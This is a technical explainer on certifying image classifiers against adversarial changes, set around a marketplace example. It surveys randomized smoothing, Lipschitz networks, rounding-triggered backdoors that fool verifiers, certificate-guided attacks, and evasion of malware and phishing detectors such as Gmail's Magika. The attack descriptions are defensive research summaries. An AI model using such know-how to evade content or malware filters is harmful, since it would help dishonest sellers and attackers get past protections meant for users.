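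The main drawback is computing time. In 2019, certifying a single image on one graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At the ImageNet rate, a test set of 1,000 images would take about 30 hours. Newer hardware is faster, and the work is easy to divide among machines. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports a speed-up of nearly ten times. But the votes on one image can't certify another, so the work must be repeated for every image.

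A company could save time by certifying only its test set and running a smaller vote on live inputs. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can't make the smoothed classifier wrong but can bring the vote so close to even that the procedure usually abstains. The marketplace would have to decide how to handle those uploads.

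### Limiting how fast the output can change

Suppose the margin changes by at most K for each unit of distance the input moves. K is then called a Lipschitz constant. If the margin at some image is m, an attacker has to move the image by at least m/K to bring the margin to zero. The radius m/K is therefore a certificate, and once K is known, computing it takes one run of the network and one division.

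In the two-unit network, the first layer stretches every change by √2, measured in ℓ2. ReLU never stretches a change, and the final sum stretches it by at most √2, so multiplying these factors gives K = 2. At the input (1, 0) the margin is 1, so the certified radius is 0.5. The certificate is exact here because the nearest input with zero margin is (0.5, 0).

It works so well because the first layer stretches all directions equally, which most layers in an ordinary network don't do. If each of ten layers doubles changes in one direction and leaves changes in the others the same, multiplication gives a K of 1,024. The true figure could be much smaller if those directions don't line up from one layer to the next, but the certificate would still shrink by a factor of 1,024. *LiST* (2026) notes that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as the NP-complete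 problems above.

Researchers therefore build networks for which multiplication gives a good value for K. They restrict each layer so that it never stretches a change, which makes K equal to 1 for the whole network, however many layers it has. Ideally the layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every change. Training then has to produce large margins within these restrictions.

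For a classifier with many categories and an ℓ2 budget, the certificate that Brau and colleagues give is

$$r=\frac{\text{top score}-\text{next score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where L limits the change in the whole list of scores. The √2 is there because a change can lower the top score and raise its rival at the same time. If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4, the radius is about 0.49, enough to cover a budget of 108/255 (0.42). If the runner-up scores 2.6, the radius is 0.35 and the image has no certificate at that budget. The calculation is so cheap that a system could do it for every photograph a seller uploads.

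This approach restricts how the network can be designed. Attention, the operation at the heart of transformer models, has no simple limit of this kind. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) also gives up ordinary convolutions, which many image classifiers use to combine neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a convolution acting on one channel at a time preserves the length of every change only if it just shifts the picture, possibly reversing its sign. The network therefore shifts some of its values by one position and otherwise relies on orthogonal matrices.

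This design let them train networks with one and two billion parameters, compared with 86 million in Lai and colleagues' largest ImageNet network from the year before. The results on ImageNet, with ℓ2 budgets, were as follows.

| Classifier | Parameters | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues (2025), with extra synthetic training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
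| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, trained for the larger budget | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed classifier (2019) | about 25 million | 1 | 57% | 37% |

Size seems to have helped less than one might expect. LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as the 2025 network but is only half a point ahead in certified accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to LipNeXt, because the 2025 network used synthetic images and reached 37.6% without them. Design mattered more than size on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection, where a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0% of the images and an earlier Lipschitz network with 1.1 billion certified 23.2% at the same budget.

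Hu and colleagues' results improve on earlier Lipschitz networks, but at a budget of 1, a smoothed classifier from 2019 had already certified a larger share of images, by almost 15 percentage points. The 2019 figure comes from a sample of 500 images, but the gap is too wide to be sampling error. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing has a small chance of certifying an image wrongly, and they consider even a rate below 0.1% unsuitable for security-critical applications. This seems too strict for a marketplace, which faces much larger uncertainties about what sellers will do. Their objection to the amount of computation is more persuasive, since smoothing needs thousands of runs where a Lipschitz network needs one.

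The table also contains two LipNeXt models, because the budgets are so far apart that the researchers trained one for each. A company that wanted the 57.0% clean accuracy could not also claim the 22.4% at the larger budget, since the two figures come from different models.

### What a change makes it necessary to repeat

The three methods reuse different parts of their work when something changes.

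| Change | Bound propagation | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another image | Propagate new ranges | Classify new noisy copies | Run the network once |
| A larger radius | Propagate wider ranges | Compare with the radius already found | Compare with the radius already found |
| Another distance | Start from a different set of allowed inputs | Use different noise, or convert the radius at a loss | Use layers built for that distance, or convert the radius at a loss |
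| Retrained weights | Repeat for every image | Repeat for every image | Recompute every margin, and K too unless the design fixes it |

Lipschitz networks come closest to a guarantee that applies to more than one model. If the design keeps the Lipschitz constant K at 1 for any weights, that bound still holds after retraining. But the certified radius also depends on the margins between class scores, which change with the weights, so it has to be computed again for each retrained model.

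A small change to the two-unit network shows why retraining voids a certificate. Suppose retraining on new data changes the final constant from −1 to −1.5. At the input (1, 0), the margin falls from 1 to 0.5, and the answer is still right. But an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can now cause an error by lowering x₁ to 0.7, which makes the margin 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1. Before retraining, no change within that budget could cause an error. A check of clean accuracy would not reveal the difference, because the answer on the unaltered input has not changed.

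Retraining doesn't necessarily make a model less robust, and a certificate with plenty of slack might well hold for slightly different weights. But someone would have to prove that it still holds, and the simplest way is usually to run the verifier again.

### The same recipe with a different seed

Even models trained in the same way on the same data can differ in certified accuracy, because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Le and Cao (2026) measured how much the seed affects certified robustness in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

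They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. Accuracy barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points.

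The choice of budget explains part of this spread. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each additional 0.001. Two networks whose certified radii typically differ by only 0.001 could therefore be about 30 points apart at 0.007. The seeds may differ much less in radius than the percentages suggest, but anyone who has to meet a fixed budget will still report the percentage at that budget.

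Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in pictures of the Martian surface. Accuracy again varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.198 points, but the certified share had a standard deviation of between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the budget.

Le and Cao compare these spreads with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, less than the maximum spread in either experiment, and they conclude that such results are now unconvincing. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they trained their networks in the ordinary way. Research on certified robustness typically uses special training or smoothing, and the study does not show how much seeds matter there. They also compared the claimed gains with the largest spread they found at any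 budget. They acknowledge that the study is preliminary, with ten seeds and one small architecture. Still, their request for confidence intervals is reasonable, and Kaulen and colleagues found, using a different method, that published gains can be misleading.

A company could train several networks and keep the one with the most certificates. To test whether a network's advantage holds on other images, Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves. On MNIST, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. For the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.311 at one budget, though this could be partly noise because there were only ten networks and 50 images in each half.

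Le and Cao consider choosing a seed this way unsound because it amounts to tuning the model on its own test. Every certificate for the chosen network remains valid for its own image, but the share of images with certificates will probably be lower on photographs that played no part in the choice. If the marketplace picks its classifier this way, its engineers should measure certified accuracy again on a fresh set of photographs, and do so each time they retrain.

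## Checking whether a proof covers the deployed system

If a verifier certifies the marketplace's new classifier on 41% of a fresh set of test photographs, the analyst still can't promise that 41% of uploads are safe from dishonest sellers. The certified answer for an upload may be wrong, sellers may make changes that the certified distance doesn't cover, and the website's servers may compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

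### When the certified answer is wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that an altered photograph can get a certificate too, because the radius is only a minimum distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. That input may be an adversarial example if the photograph is unaltered and correctly classified, or the unaltered original if the photograph has been altered.

The constant classifier in their example can even get certificates of a respectable size. Suppose it uses randomized smoothing, and 75% of the noisy copies come out as "permitted" whatever the photograph shows. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives

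$$r=\frac{0.5}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.75)-\Phi^{-1}(0.25)\right)\approx 0.25\times 1.35\approx 0.34.$$

Every photograph of a banned item therefore gets a true certificate with radius 0.34.

A large radius doesn't show that a photograph is unaltered, because an attacker can aim for one on purpose. Attacked photographs may get smaller radii than unaltered ones, since many attackers stop soon after they reach a wrong category, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack designed to produce large radii. Most attacks keep the change to the image small, but this one allows a large change and penalises rough textures and shifts in colour so that the result still looks natural. To get a large radius from a smoothed classifier, the attack adjusts the image until its noisy copies agree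 on a wrong category.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unaltered images. Their average was also larger at the other three noise levels. The ImageNet results were less clear. The averages were almost equal at σ = 0.25 (0.31 and 0.30), but at σ = 0.5 the attacked images averaged 0.38 and the unaltered ones 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues tried ten of the 999 wrong categories on ImageNet to save computing time, so a fuller search might have produced larger radii.

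If the marketplace sent photographs with small radii to a human reviewer, it might therefore catch some attacks on a classifier like the ImageNet one. With the CIFAR-10 classifiers, it would tend to send unaltered photographs to the reviewer and let the attacked ones through. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that all the certificates in this experiment were true, because the attacker had changed each image by more than the certified radius.

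Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. The marketplace could therefore have people check every upload without a certificate, but with 41% certified accuracy, that could be up to 59% of all uploads.

### What a certificate tells an attacker

An attacker can also use certified radii to narrow the search for adversarial examples. If the original photograph has a radius of 0.4, no adversarial example lies within 0.4 of it, so the attacker can skip that region. Suppose the attacker then finds an adversarial example at a distance of 1.5, and the classifier certifies its wrong answer with a radius of 0.3. Every image within 0.3 of that example gets the same wrong answer, so the attacker can move almost 0.3 back towards the original without further testing, which makes the change smaller and harder to notice. The attacker can then repeat the step using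 the radius at the new point.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses a model's robustness certificates to find adversarial changes. It produced the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller. They advise keeping certificates, and the vote shares behind them, strictly confidential.

This is sensible advice, but it would not stop the attacker in the experiment, who could calculate the model's gradients and knew roughly how much noise the classifier added. Anyone with that much access can compute the certificates themselves. Confidentiality matters more against a seller who sees only the website's decision, though the experiment doesn't show how much such a seller would gain from also seeing the radii. The marketplace has no reason to display them. Its overall certified accuracy is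 less sensitive because a percentage doesn't reveal the radius of any particular photograph.

None of this breaks a certificate. The smaller adversarial examples still lie outside the certified radius of the original image.

### Converting one distance into another

An ℓ2 certificate limits the total change. The analyst may want to know what it guarantees against a seller who changes every colour value slightly, which is an ℓ∞ question. Suppose no value changes by more than t. Each squared change is then at most t², so for an image with d values,

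$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{d\,t^2}=t\sqrt d .$$

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every change of at most t to each of d input values if t√d is at most r, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ budget is r/√d. The radius alone can't guarantee a larger budget, because changing every value by r/√d already produces a change of ℓ2 size r.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/388, or about 0.0026. Stored photographs use whole brightness steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the converted guarantee doesn't cover even a one-step change. The original ℓ2 certificate does cover one-step changes to any 65,025 of the values, or 43% of them, but not a seller brightening the entire photograph by one step.

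Guaranteeing the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on an image of this size requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. The standard smoothing procedure with σ = 1 can certify a radius of at most about 3.8, even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. The conversion loses less on small images. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of just under 2/255.

In the other direction, the number of pixels makes no difference. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 8/255 and no more, because an ℓ2 attacker may spend the whole budget on one value. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for both directions. It uses the ℓp family of distances, which raise each change to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root (ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows). A certificate with ℓp radius r guarantees an ℓq radius of

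$$\min\left(d^{\,1/q-1/p},\,1\right)\,r ,$$

where 1/∞ counts as zero. Beyond that radius, adversarial examples are possible but not certain. A model with a converted budget of 0.0026 might withstand much larger changes, and a separate ℓ∞ proof could show it.

For some changes, neither distance is a sensible measure. Consider a 224-pixel-high picture that is black on the left and white on the right. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel turns 224 black pixels white, which changes 672 colour values from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 length of this change is √672, or about 26, although hardly anyone would notice it. Cullen and colleagues warn that, for this reason, ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. A certificate with radius 1 would still be correct for this picture, but it wouldn't protect against a seller who moves the camera.

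A radius also means little without knowledge of the data. Cullen and colleagues note that all the other images in a dataset, or none of them, might lie within a distance of 2 from a given image. The marketplace's engineers could give the analyst some sense of scale by measuring how far apart two photographs of the same item usually are.

### The network in the proof and the network on the server

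A verifier usually works on an exported copy of the network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how that copy can differ from the program that runs. Some export tools record only the operations that the program performs in one trial run, so they can miss parts that other inputs would use. The two versions may also treat the border of an image differently. When they differ, the proof applies to the exported copy and may not hold for the deployed program.

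TorchLean is designed to close this gap by defining the network once in Lean, a language for writing both programs and computer-checked proofs. It uses the same definition to run the network and to check certificates. But the routines that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics cards remain outside the proof, a boundary that George and colleagues state explicitly.

Preparing the input can cause a similar mismatch. If the marketplace shrinks each photograph before classifying it, a certificate for the network covers changes to the shrunken copy, but the seller alters the original. Somebody has to work out how much a change to the original can alter the shrunken copy.

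### Rounding

Even when the verifier has the right network, the server's arithmetic differs from the arithmetic in the proof. Most proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 2²⁴ + 2. A computer that works out 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in this format gets 0, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. It gets 1 if it uses the 64-bit format or does the subtraction first.

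A network adds up long lists of numbers, and a graphics card splits the work among many processors. The order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many images the system processes together. According to *TAO* (2025), variation in how the hardware schedules the work can even make a deployed system's results differ between runs.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the result of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed system could produce, including the effects of rounding. Many verifiers round their bounds outwards to stay theoretically sound, but this doesn't make them practically sound.

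In one of their constructions, a unit adds up 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it again. No step needs rounding in that order, so the result is 512, and bound propagation in the same order gives a range that contains only 512. But if the server starts with 2²⁴, each 1 is lost to rounding as it is added, and the result is 0, which the verifier has ruled out.

Szász and colleagues used units of this kind to build backdoors into an MNIST classifier, so that an unexpected result would make it give wrong answers. Some of the backdoors responded to the order of the additions and others to the number format. They tested the order-based versions in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a processor or a graphics card, and batches of one or ten images. One network running in PyTorch on a graphics card had an accuracy of 0.11% with batches of one image and 98.11%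 with batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of them, because each network could be run in a way that gave wrong answers. All ten configurations passed on the easiest order-based backdoor, and four passed on a harder one. None passed on the hardest, or on the network that responded to the number format. They attribute the four successes to luck, since their proofs show that these methods can't guarantee such a result.

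The hardest order-based backdoor never switched on in any of the eight environments, so that failure depends on an order of additions that is possible but was not observed. The failure over number formats is more worrying, because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both common. All these networks came from an attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a certificate for an ordinary model.

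If a marketplace downloads a model from a stranger, the batch-size result means that an engineer testing in batches of ten could see 98% accuracy while the live site, which classifies each upload as it arrives, gets almost everything wrong. The engineer should test with the same hardware, library and batch size as the live system. Even that test would catch only a crude backdoor, because the hidden behaviour could be as narrow as approving one seller's items.

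Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier. They expect such a verifier to need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed order of operations. If the order is fixed and known, bound propagation can follow it exactly, with the same number format and rounding rules. The marketplace would then have to rerun the verifier whenever it changed the order, number format or rounding rules.

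### False certificates from certification software

Programming errors can also produce false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined an earlier research tool that certifies networks from their Lipschitz constants. They trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged, but a bug made the tool compute far too small a Lipschitz constant. It reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

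A second bug made the program certify an input at any radius if all categories had equal scores. An attacker who knew the weights could search for such inputs. The program's method for estimating the Lipschitz constant was also unsafe, because it approached the true value from below. If it stopped early, the estimate was too small and the certified radius was too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check code against a written specification. It approaches the constant from above and uses exact fractions, so its own arithmetic doesn't round. On an MNIST classifier trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of test images at a budget of 0.3, almost the same as the earlier program's 95.76%. But it handles only simple fully connected networks, and the best CIFAR-10 classifier they trained for it had a clean accuracy of 57.7%.

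This work repaired the certifier's code and arithmetic, but its proof still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates caused by this assumption. For three normally trained classifiers, he found some at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. He found none at the standard budgets of 0.141 to 0.3.

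Murray then changed the weights as an attacker might. He added a million to every value in the MNIST classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But near a million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding distorts the small differences that determine the answer. The altered classifier kept 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a budget of 0.3. For 24 of those certified images, Murray found another image within the budget that got a different answer. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates. These are minimum counts, since the search can miss some.

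Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. A Lipschitz certifier normally checks that the margin m exceeds Lε, where L limits how fast the margin can change. He adds a term for rounding:

$$m > L\varepsilon + E .$$

Here E is an upper bound on the combined rounding error at the input and at any other input within the budget. The attacker's million makes E so large that the new certifier issues no certificates at the standard budgets for any of the altered classifiers. For normal classifiers, engineers can often tighten E before release by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. The table shows how certified accuracy changes when the certifier accounts for rounding.

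| Task | ℓ2 budget | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |

The loss in certified accuracy is small except on CIFAR-10. The character classifier has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 one but loses less than a percentage point, so network size isn't the cause. Murray's rounding bound grows with the size of the input values, and CIFAR-10 images are much larger relative to their perturbation budget. Other methods can lose far more. ERAN, another public verifier that accounts for rounding, had a certified accuracy of 0.02% or less on four of five image classifiers in its standard 32-bit setting.

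A proof assistant checked the theory behind Murray's guarantee, but not the Python program that issues the certificates. Murray used generative AI to write that program, audited the result, and compared part of its output with the verified certifier's. He ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor. The theory doesn't yet cover fused operations, which combine several steps into one, or specialised and low-precision hardware. Many live systems depend on these for speed.

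*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies general software verifiers directly to the code that implements a network, which would cover the rounding in that code. However, Murray reports that the verifiers solve few of the study's problems, even though the largest network tested has only 170,000 parameters.

### Is a partial guarantee better than none?

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't provide complete protection, but they expect that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences and stop improving the model. They also argue that even if certificates are for technical users at this stage, other people will rely on the results without understanding the limits.

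They don't measure how anyone behaves after receiving a certificate, so this is a prediction, but it is plausible because many of the analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that machine-learning frameworks were already secure against attack. The risk of false confidence is a reason to describe a certificate accurately, with its distance and radius, but a correct certificate is still useful. If the model reads a photograph correctly and has a valid certificate for it, a seller can't change the model's answer with pixel changes that stay within the certified radius. This holds even though some wrong answers are certified, radii can help attackers, and guarantees for one distance convert poorly to another.

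The reply fails when the certificate is false for the running system. A bug in the certifier or a faulty export can leave the marketplace without even a partial guarantee. Rounding can do the same, but the risk depends on where the model came from. If the company trained the classifier itself in the usual way, Murray's results suggest that the risk is small at ordinary budgets. If an outsider supplied the weights, the analyst should not accept certificates from software that ignores rounding.

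A certificate can also be correct but irrelevant to the analyst's decision. If sellers crop and rotate their photographs, a proof about small ℓ2 changes is not evidence that the classifier will stop them.

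## Choosing which attacks to test against

The marketplace's analyst worries that banned goods will appear on the site. Engineers can't design a test from that worry alone, because it doesn't specify what a dishonest seller would do. The analyst has to settle five points first.

| Point to settle | Example for the marketplace |
|---|---|
| Goal | The seller wants a banned item to pass, so the test can ignore attacks that get permitted items blocked. |
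| Access | A seller who has the model's weights can calculate which changes work best. A seller who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" has to use trial and error. |
| Queries | A limit of 50 uploads a day stops a search that needs thousands, unless the seller can open more accounts. |
| Permitted changes | Buyers still have to recognise the item in the altered photograph. |
| Cheapest alternative | If the site doesn't scan one of its categories, the seller can list the item there and ignore the classifier. |

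Engineers can use the answers to turn the worry into a testable claim. For example, they could test whether a seller with one ordinary account, who sees only the site's decision and makes at most 50 attempts, can get a recognisable photograph of a banned item accepted.

### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics while researchers concentrate on sophisticated ones. The team, which included people from Meta and a commercial security lab, based this on three case studies and a review of published papers.

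One case study describes how Facebook stops spam. A post has to pass four layers of checks, which look in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity, and banned content. The image and text classifiers that most papers attack are in the last layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get a different response the next time. An attack that needs thousands of clear results from the classifier would probably trigger the automation check first. The case study doesn't report how much spam gets through.

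The phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues cite also comes from this paper. In July 2022, a security company's detector marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain, and two of the researchers went through about half of them to find 100 possible adversarial examples. The attackers had altered the style of the imitated company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, sometimes combining several tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that the attackers used a model's gradients to calculate these changes, though they say they can't be certain.

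The researchers' method could have missed the attacks they were looking for. A fully successful attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, which would have kept it out of the uncertain group. The researchers also chose their 100 pages by eye, which would miss changes too small to see. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks and that these sometimes work, but it is weak evidence that calculated attacks are rare.

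The third case study is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fooled every detector with every page. The number of queries each team used doesn't show how much human effort its attack took. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982, but the winners were two experts who finished on the last of the 42 days, while the fourth-placed team had probably automated most of its work. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12 with 608 queries. Days are an imperfect measure of effort too, since the winners deliberately waited to see how others were doing. Still, a limit on uploads would hinder an automated search much more than it would hinder a seller who knows how to disguise an item.

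The review covered all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 27% didn't mention costs. An analyst who picks the attacks researchers study most may therefore test something quite different from what the company's attackers do.

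This evidence is several years old, and relative costs may have changed since. The paper quotes the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, as saying that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not calculating an adversarial example. If building such a tool becomes cheaper, calculated attacks become more attractive.

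### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their AI systems. They compared the answers with what researchers assume in the six most studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model theft, and two privacy attacks, one that infers whether a particular record was in the training data and one that infers general properties of that data. Each attack was possible against some of the systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than practitioners give outsiders.

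A white-box evasion attack requires the attacker to obtain the model and submit inputs to it. Only 4.1% of the practitioners let outsiders do both. The share rises to 34.6% for attacks that only require submitting inputs. Outsiders had access to the training data in 6.6% of cases, although they might also tamper with public data before a company collects it.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could submit. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that published attacks needed.

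| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers | Model-theft papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues point out that the attacks in most of the evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that few practitioners reported. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 50,000, and about 29% of the practitioners allowed at least 100. A company should compare an attack with its own query limit, not the typical one.

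These figures come from people recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and 70 of the 271 left some questions unanswered. The figures also cover only the access that companies intend to give. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1%) had taken somebody else's model and trained it further on their own data. If the original is public, an attacker can practise on a model similar to the company's without sending the company's model any queries.

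### Changes that leave the input usable

A small pixel distance is a reasonable limit for photographs because people will still recognise the subject. Other inputs need other limits.

| Input | What must remain true after the change | How researchers measure the change |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | People recognise the subject | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance |
| Spam email | The reader understands the message | Number of words added or altered |
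| Windows program | It runs and does the same thing | Number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced |
| Row in a table | Every value is possible, and so is the combination | Rules for each column |

Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, explain that pixel-style noise is useless against a malware detector because a single misplaced byte can stop a program from running. But the format of Windows programs leaves room for a lot of content that doesn't affect what the program does. In one of their experiments, the attack added about 700 kilobytes on average and evaded a detector with between 10 and 500 queries, whereas earlier black-box attacks typically needed tens of thousands.

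They also altered one copy of Petya, a well-known ransomware program, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many commercial scanners. The number of scanners that detected it fell from 59 to 40. This is a single file from 2022, and most of the scanners still caught it, but the attack was not designed for any of the 19 it evaded.

Tables have stricter rules. For instance, a network-security table may record each connection's state in a group of columns, one for each possible state, with a 1 in the column for the actual state and 0 in the others. An attack designed for images doesn't follow this rule and may put any number in any column.

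In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on a model that detects network intrusions, using 1,000 rows of data, and checked with their own software, AURORA, whether the altered rows were possible. An attack developed for images changed the model's answer on 81.8% of the rows, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. When the researchers forced the altered rows back into a valid form, the share fell to 42.9%.

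A realistic attack can still be strong. A2PM, an attack that respects the structure of tables, changed the model's answer on 89.2% of the rows. The model's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 11.3%, and the attack took less than a fifth of a second. AURORA gives each model a robustness score out of 100, which discounts impossible rows. In the worst case, the model scored 73 against the unsuitable attacks and 13 against the suitable ones. Someone who tested the model only with the unsuitable attacks and discounted the impossible rows could have approved it, even though A2PM defeats it on most rows. The other suitable attacks, image attacks adapted to keep the rows valid, did less damage. One changed the answer on 9.4% of the rows and another on none.

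The test covered only one model with four features, and the researchers were testing their own software. AURORA's checks are also incomplete because they mostly treat each column separately. For example, a row could pass them while describing a reset connection under UDP, a protocol that doesn't use connections. Even when a row makes sense, the attacker still has to produce network traffic that matches it.

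### A calculated attack on a real malware detector

The studies so far suggest that calculated attacks are rarely an attacker's easiest option. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible exception in Gmail. Most of the team worked at Google, which gave permission for the study.

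Running every specialised malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail used a small model called Magika to help identify each file's type and send it to the right scanner. If Magika misidentified a PDF, the file might never reach the PDF scanner. Instead of trying to fool a specialised scanner, which is hard, an attacker could fool the much simpler Magika.

Google had also published Magika, and Gmail was using the published weights, so anyone could download the model and calculate an attack on it. The researchers made it misidentify 90% of the files in each of seven common formats by changing at most 13 bytes, while keeping to the rules of each format.

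The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that reached an inbox. To test the whole system, the researchers sent one malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived. The file also had to pass other checks, and popular antivirus scanners had not detected it even before it was altered. Some recipients' computers might not have opened it correctly. The experiment shows that malware could get through this way but not how often, and there is no sign that criminals had done so.

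Nasr and colleagues are also careful in interpreting the 13 bytes, which they use to compare defences. The number works well for that, but it would make a poor perturbation budget because an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, and a malicious file is just as harmful with 1,000 altered bytes as with 13. A proof that Magika withstands 13 altered bytes would not stop an attacker who changed 14.

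Keeping the weights secret would not have been enough to stop these attacks. With ten altered bytes, an attack succeeded 90% of the time when the researchers calculated it using the target model's own weights, and 35% of the time when they used a copy trained from a different random seed. Calculating the attack against several such copies at once raised the success rate most of the way to 90%.

### Can system design replace a robust model?

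*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies should change the system around the model rather than the model itself. Robust models can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train, and they make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Those mistakes affect every user, even if attacks are rare.

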